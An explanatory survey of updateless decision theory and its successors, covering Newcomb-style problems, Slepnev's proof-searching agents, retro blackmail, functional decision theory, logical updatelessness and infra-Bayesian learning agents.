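A CDT agent might reach the advance policy without ignoring anything if it suspected it was Omega's simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigated how widely this idea applies.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the large box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

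The same reasoning works with transparent boxes, since the full box might be part of the simulation. Under the original rule, suppose the agent would take both boxes on finding the large one empty. It should then leave the $1,000 beside a full box if it thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that it is the simulation. (This assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money.)

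Many predictors don't simulate anybody. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a function to describe how the behaviour of a predictor or twin depends on the agent's policy. From this function, they calculated the probability the agent should assign to being that predictor or twin. They proved that if the function is differentiable (roughly, it changes smoothly), a CDT agent with these beliefs can always settle on the best advance policy.

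However, the agent may settle on a worse policy. A policy qualifies if no small change to it would initially raise its expected utility, so the agent can get stuck much as UDT1.01 can. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, for some functions with sudden jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs makes CDT permit the best policy. By "reasonable", they mean that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur.

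The result brings CDT closer to UDT than Schwarz's examples suggest. But it won't persuade Schwarz, because the agent has to take seriously the idea that it is somebody else's prediction, even when the predictor runs no simulation.

### Updatelessness as keeping a commitment

A more recent proposal keeps the policy but drops the claim that every act it requires is rational. Its proposer calls the subject "commitment theory". The agent commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, and decision theorists can still call some of the resulting acts irrational.

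The proposal's test case is adapted from one by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Omega, now long dead, left two transparent boxes, and you must take one. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take you a few hours to clean up. Omega put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

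Most people would accept in advance a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to avoid hours of cleaning. So the best policy is to take the left-hand box, even though you then burn to death. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to functional decision theory. The proposer thinks following this policy is easier to understand as loyalty to a past self, but doubts that this framing works in the end.

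Both readings require the same acts, so much of the remaining dispute is about the word "rational". The commitment reading also doesn't specify when the imagined commitment takes place. Someone who grew up in a sect and later left it may not want to follow the policy she would have chosen at age ten.

Sometimes an agent never has a moment when it knows the rules but not the outcome. For example, Omega could use a digit of pi in counterfactual mugging instead of a coin, and the agent might have learned that digit years before it heard of Omega. In UDT, the prior supplies the point of view the agent never had. A programmer can choose a prior for an artificial agent, but a person who wants to follow the theory has no obvious way to choose one.

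### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He recalled that it had looked like a clear advance at first because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the others would stay open. He listed some of the unsolved problems that year.

UDT has trouble with values that refer to oneself. Its utility function ranks histories of whole programs, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me", so an agent that wants money for itself rather than for its exact copy can't express this preference. Humans seem to have such preferences, but these preferences aren't reflectively consistent. Before being copied, you would want both future people to share fairly, but afterwards each wants more for itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own mathematical programme for describing agents, replied that failing to commit in advance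 to caring about your copies is a failure of rationality. That may be good advice, but following it would mean changing one's values to fit the theory.

Dai's second doubt is about anthropic reasoning, the subject that first led him to UDT. In his 1997 puzzle, you wake up with a duplicate if a coin lands heads and alone if it lands tails. Suppose everyone who wakes up can take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.50 on tails. If you care about total winnings, accepting is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.25, so you accept, as if heads had a probability of 2/3. If you care about average winnings per person, accepting is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25, so you refuse, as if the probability were 1/2.

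UDT thus turns a dispute about probabilities into a choice between preferences. Dai had no particular argument that this is wrong, but he worried that it doesn't solve the problem until someone explains where the preferences come from or which ones are right, and people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

He also pointed out that a UDT agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so its correlation with another agent is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans can't read themselves this way. One reply was that people already reason similarly when they vote because of what would happen if nobody did. But a voter can't learn from that reasoning how many other people's decisions are correlated with hers. If she votes because of an unusual theory of choice, her decision may have little correlation with those of people who vote out of habit.

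### Two cooperators and a defector

Another item on the list was a game Dai had described in August 2009. Omega has two AI systems that run a UDT-like decision theory and can't modify themselves, and you design a third. Omega shows your design to the first two, then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither player knows which opponent it faces. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

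Suppose you submit a CDT agent. Each of Omega's agents has a 1/2 chance of facing the other, which will make the same choice, and a 1/2 chance of facing yours, which will defect:

- Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5.
- Defecting is worth 1, because both possible opponents then defect.

So Omega's agents cooperate and average 2.5. Your CDT agent always meets a cooperator and gets 6. If you had submitted another UDT-like agent, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. Submitting the CDT agent is therefore the better choice, even if you follow a UDT-like theory yourself.

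The advantage also holds with more than three players. In a large population where a fraction q are UDT-like, the UDT-like agents average 5q when they cooperate, and CDT agents average 6q + (1 − q) = 5q + 1. The UDT-like agents keep cooperating as long as 5q is greater than 1, so the CDT agents' share of the population can grow until it reaches four-fifths.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, describes the same problem with one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theories, a family that includes UDT. He replied first that the advantage doesn't come from CDT itself, since a slightly different logical agent whose choices didn't match the others' could defect just as profitably. His second reply was that the contest is unfair, because 98 opponents mirror the logical agent's choice but none mirror the CDT agent's. He compared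 it to finding a $20 bill on the street when Omega has already bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm would pick it up. The CDT agent can take the money without that consequence, and thinks both agents had the same opportunity.

Yudkowsky nevertheless conceded that the tournament seems fairly natural, and that such examples technically refute the claim that logical agents do well on every problem that is fair to CDT agents and on others too. His first reply also has a drawback, because if a small difference in code is enough to break the correlation, UDT agents written by different people may not cooperate with each other at all.

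Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that Omega's agents might defect whenever you submit a CDT agent, to discourage you from doing so. That threat could sway a designer who responds to incentives. But another participant pointed out that a CDT agent might arise from a random mutation, which no threat can deter.

In the 2023 discussion, somebody argued that the game simply favours a small group that can defect against a large one. Dai replied that the roles aren't symmetrical. A lone UDT-like agent among CDT agents gains nothing, because everyone defects and gets 1. Kosoy argued that no decision theory can win against every opponent. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, any sensible agent swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock does better. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, whereas a CDT agent in his game can choose whether to become more like UDT and has a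 good reason not to.

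## Working out what a choice would imply: Slepnev's models and MIRI's research

UDT ranks outputs by what would follow from each of them, and Dai left that estimate to an unspecified mathematical intuition. Specifying how to make the estimate is hard because the agent is a fixed program, which can return only one output on a given input. The claim that it returns a different output is mathematically false, and in standard logic a false statement implies every other statement. If an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, the statement "if it takes both, it gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if it takes both, it gets a trillion dollars".

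UDT therefore needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a fixed algorithm returned an output that it doesn't return. The theory has to accept the first statement and reject the second. People seem able to make such judgements. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein, gives the example that internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answer is quick to check were also quick to solve). That would still sound right after somebody had proved that P doesn't equal NP, even though logic alone would then support the opposite conclusion equally well.

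### An agent that searches for proofs

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev solved the problem for some simple cases, using an idea he had developed with Nesov. The world is a program U, and the agent is a subprogram A that can read the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the large box and once to determine the payout. A()=1 means the agent takes one box, and A()=2 means it takes both.

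The agent can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that detects whether any given program will ever stop. A program that checks every possible proof until it finds a proof of some statement will stop only if that statement is provable. With the oracle, the agent can therefore find out what is provable in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It then follows three steps:

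1. If S proves that A()≠a for some action a, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In the first step, the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Slepnev calls this odd-looking rule "playing chicken with the universe", and Nesov had worked it out that April. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to use the rule. If S proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false. So a sound S can't rule out any action, and the agent never gets a provably false premise from which it could derive anything.

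Slepnev used two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box. The first is that S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Both implications follow from the code of U, without any knowledge of how A works.

The second lemma is that S proves no other values. Suppose it also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that A()≠1. By the first step, the agent would then return 1, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the agent finds only the two sensible values, compares them and takes one box.

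S can't prove the second lemma, which depends on S being sound. Someone reasoning from stronger assumptions can work out what the agent will do, but the agent can't do so within S. The agent doesn't need to be told which programs are copies of it. The argument still works if the predictor runs a differently written program that S can prove equivalent to A. It also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

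### Where proof search fails

No real computer has a halting oracle. An earlier version of the agent searched only for proofs up to a fixed length, which left it open to spurious proofs. If it first finds a proof that taking one box implies a payoff of $0, it compares that with $1,000 and takes both boxes. "A()=1" is then false, which makes the implication true, so the soundness of S doesn't protect the agent. Such a proof can exist because it can refer to itself and show that an agent that finds it will take both boxes.

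A suitable length limit can prevent this in particular problems, but the description of the world doesn't determine what the limit should be. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one reader suggested rejecting an implication if its shortest proof works by showing that the agent won't take the action. The reply was that one could rig the formal system to make the sensible proofs longer.

Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. But if the predictor's run of A and the real run randomize independently, an agent that expects to take both boxes imagines taking one by accident while the predictor's run still takes both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. Taking one box then looks worthless, as it does to a CDT agent. The two runs could share the same randomness, but then somebody has to identify every copy of the agent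 in advance, which the proof search was supposed to make unnecessary.

Extra computing power can also leave an agent worse off. In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor has limited computing power and the agent has enough to simulate it completely. The agent works out what is in the large box, treats that as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can predict this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the large box empty. An agent that couldn't run the simulation might have got the million. Participants in the 2011 discussion admitted they had "no good story" for problems like this.

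*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar game that Slepnev devised. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. The agent ends up with less than the human because only it can predict the other player's choice.

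### Versions in arithmetic and modal logic

In a set of slides, Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, replaced the programs with sentences of arithmetic. For Newcomb's problem, A is true if the agent takes one box and P is true if the predictor expects that. B1 and B2 are true if the agent gets the $1,000 and the $1,000,000. The problem then consists of three equivalences:

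- P ↔ A
- B1 ↔ ¬A
- B2 ↔ P

A fourth equivalence defines A by a search that starts with the best outcome. The agent first checks whether taking one box provably gets it the contents of both boxes, then whether taking both boxes does. If neither does, it checks whether either action provably gets it the million alone, and so on through worse outcomes. It finds that taking one box provably gets the million, so it takes one box.

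The same definitions work in provability logic, a kind of modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". This version gives the same answers without an oracle, because an ordinary computer can always determine whether a formula of the logic is valid, but the problem has to be simple enough to write in this form. Slepnev wanted to define the correct decision regardless of how much reasoning it takes. He wasn't trying to build efficient AI or to model human decisions.

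### Retro blackmail

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had made Slepnev an unpaid research associate in December 2011. Its researchers took up UDT because they thought people should be able to define a good decision before trusting a powerful AI system to approximate one. Soares and Fallenstein divided UDT into two ideas. The first is policy selection, as in UDT1.1. The second is to evaluate each policy by logical counterfactuals, supposing that the algorithm's output changes everywhere the algorithm runs.

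A CDT agent could adopt the first idea without the second, and in some cases that is enough. Suppose a researcher who can predict AI systems perfectly obtains the source code of a wealthy trading agent. She has a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She doesn't want to lose money, so she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an ordinary CDT agent would pay, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, and this makes it a good target. A CDT agent that had chosen a policy before she got the code would have chosen to refuse, because that would have caused her to leave it alone.

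In retro blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein change when the researcher gets her information. She bases her prediction on a copy of the agent's original code. After she gets the copy, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse. She knows this and takes it into account. The agent should clearly rewrite itself, since she would see from the original code that it was going to.

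But a CDT agent treats the copy she is studying as independent of itself. If that copy declines the rewrite, she will release the virus whatever the real agent does, and the agent will then be better off if it can pay. So the agent declines. If it is certain that the copy will decline, it would pay up to $50 million, the difference between the two losses, to avoid the rewrite. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help, because no policy the agent adopts now can causally affect a copy that already exists. The agent has to recognize that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

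A proof-based UDT agent gets this right even without the chance to rewrite itself. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. It can't prove that paying leads to no loss, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It refuses because it can prove that refusing leads to no loss, as the researcher's copy of the agent would also refuse and she therefore wouldn't release the virus.

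### Two attempts at a general method

Soares and Fallenstein first considered drawing a graph of the world in which each algorithm has its own node, with arrows to everything that depends on its output. To evaluate a policy, the agent would change its own node and follow the arrows. Drawing the graph is difficult because the agent would have to recognize its algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also need a rule for an opponent that copies it 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, and for one that has only a rough idea of how it thinks.

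The second attempt was proof search, which needs no graph because a proof can identify the copies. But it can go wrong on another program. For example, a program might always choose Low and get 1, when Med would give it 2 and High would give it 3. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never chooses Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it will select Med as the program's best option.

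Soares and Fallenstein explain why an agent running the search on itself avoids this mistake. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the agent wouldn't take some action, there would also be a proof that the action led to the best outcome on the list. The search starts with that outcome, so the agent would take the action, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another action that provably led to the same outcome. Starting from the best outcome serves the same purpose as Slepnev's first step. An agent can use proof search to choose an action in these cases, but proof search isn't a general account of what would have happened if an algorithm had behaved differently.

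It also doesn't extend easily to uncertain worlds, where the agent needs probabilities instead of proofs. The natural approach is to condition on the statement that the algorithm returns a given output. That statement is false for every output except the one the algorithm actually returns, so a reasoner who knew that output would again be conditioning on something with probability 0 when considering any other.

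### Timeless and functional decision theory

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which preceded Dai's theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of an abstract computation. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering the same idea independently. A TDT agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy, but it updates on what it sees, so in counterfactual mugging it refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Dai and Nesov jointly with the next major step, which was to stop updating.

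In *New paper* (2017), which announced the first paper on functional decision theory (FDT), MIRI described FDT as TDT's successor and a generalization of UDT, and called TDT's conditioning on observations a mistake. By then "UDT" could mean Dai's original version, UDT1.1 or one of the proof-based agents, which MIRI considered useful toy models that nobody recommended following. FDT was meant to cover most of what these had in common while making fewer philosophical commitments and being easier to explain to outsiders.

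FDT does not update in the usual sense. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent's model of the world has a separate variable for its output on each possible observation. When the agent sees a full box, it asks what would follow if its output on "full" were different, without first ruling out the worlds where the box is empty. The observation therefore determines which variable the agent changes, much as the input does in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy instead of a single action, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

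FDT has the same gap as UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its algorithm, and they say that finding such a graph from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They regard this as a technical difficulty, because mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. That is some evidence that a method exists. But a mathematician usually doesn't know yet which conjectures are false, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own choice.

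MIRI presented FDT as a clear advance on CDT and EDT. Dai suggested in 2023 that this might have been the wrong way to interest academic philosophers. He thought MIRI might have done better to argue that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realized, with many open problems where there had seemed to be one.

### Being updateless about mathematics

Suppose again that Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin in counterfactual mugging, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. An agent that knows the digit is even sees only a loss of $100, because a world in which the digit is odd would be a logical contradiction.

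Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy without taking account of either ordinary observations or such mathematical facts. This is harder than ignoring a coin toss. The result of a toss arrives as an input, so an agent can leave it out of its calculations, but the agent might work out a digit of pi while evaluating its policies.

One proposal is for the agent to choose its policy early, using strictly limited computing power. The policy is a program that specifies how to act on the results of longer calculations once the agent can perform them. Dai had suggested something similar in 2011 under the name UDT2. He worried that an agent with too little computing power at the early stage might make a terrible choice because its estimates were poor, while one with too much would learn the facts it was supposed to ignore.

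The choice is worse when several developers build such agents. Each developer wants its own agent to commit early so that the others have to work around the commitment, which gives each a reason to let its agent think less than it should. This is called a commitment race.

Researchers also tried starting from a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm that UDT1.01 was meant to use for its beliefs. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that has been given no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that an agent built on one didn't work because it was uncertain about which logical theory was true, which is different from not knowing what a computation will return. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Abram Demski, questions whether full updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial kind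 that comes from choosing a policy early.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, answered people who expected superintelligent systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. He argued that nobody knows a fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness, that such systems wouldn't necessarily adopt it, and that it wouldn't greatly improve bargaining between them. Dai's worry about commitment races supports the last point, since agents that commit early can make incompatible demands.

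*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega makes repeated requests that all depend on one coin toss. A UDT agent whose prior gives tails a probability of 1/2 will pay every time. After a thousand requests, it has lost $100,000 on a toss whose result it has known since the first request. "Open-minded" updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it discovers possibilities it had not considered, but not merely because it has seen how the coin landed.

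Demski has also studied whether updateless agents would keep the same decision procedure over time, a property he calls tiling. Earlier work on tiling required an agent to prove that its successors' actions would meet some standard. This was difficult because Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead considered agents that maximize expected utility, and sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT.

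### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy is more optimistic. She has helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't form an exact model of the world, partly because the world contains them and other agents just as complicated. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions without deciding how likely each one is. It judges each policy by its expected result under the distribution least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the best such result.

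In the 2023 discussion of Dai's doubts, Kosoy said that progress on this theory had strengthened the case that UDT was "morally" correct. She meant that its basic intuition and many of its recommendations were justified, not that any existing formal version was right. Dai was unpersuaded because, in his experience, an approach to a philosophical problem could look very close to success and then run into new difficulties. He admitted that his scepticism about new ideas had once backfired badly, when he paid little attention to an early message from Bitcoin's creator.

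The same exchange gave some support to his caution. Kosoy had first suggested that in Dai's three-player game her agents would always reach an efficient outcome, one where no player could do better without another doing worse. While working out the details, she found that this was wrong, because sufficiently different agents might all defect, although identical ones would all cooperate.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working learning agent of this kind. Each of its hypotheses consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Under a hypothesis, a plan's value is λ times its expected reward under μ, plus b. When an observation rules out part of the distribution, the agent adds to b the reward it had expected from that part. For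 example, if the observation rules out a case worth 10 that had probability 1/2, b goes up by 5.

With only one hypothesis, the offset adds the same amount to every remaining option, so it does not affect the choice and the agent behaves like a Bayesian. With several hypotheses, the offset can change which one is worst. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which is also the aim of UDT.

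Planning for the worst case can lower an agent's score when risks are rare. In one test, the option with the higher reward usually carried a small risk of losing 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly treated this risk as rare had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when the risk was rare, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible score, while a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior fell only 0.4 points short.

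For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. With these amounts, taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent correctly took one box above that accuracy and both below it.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent would do the same. The agent in the test also had nothing to learn, because they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a formula for how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. Slepnev's agent had to find that formula by proof.
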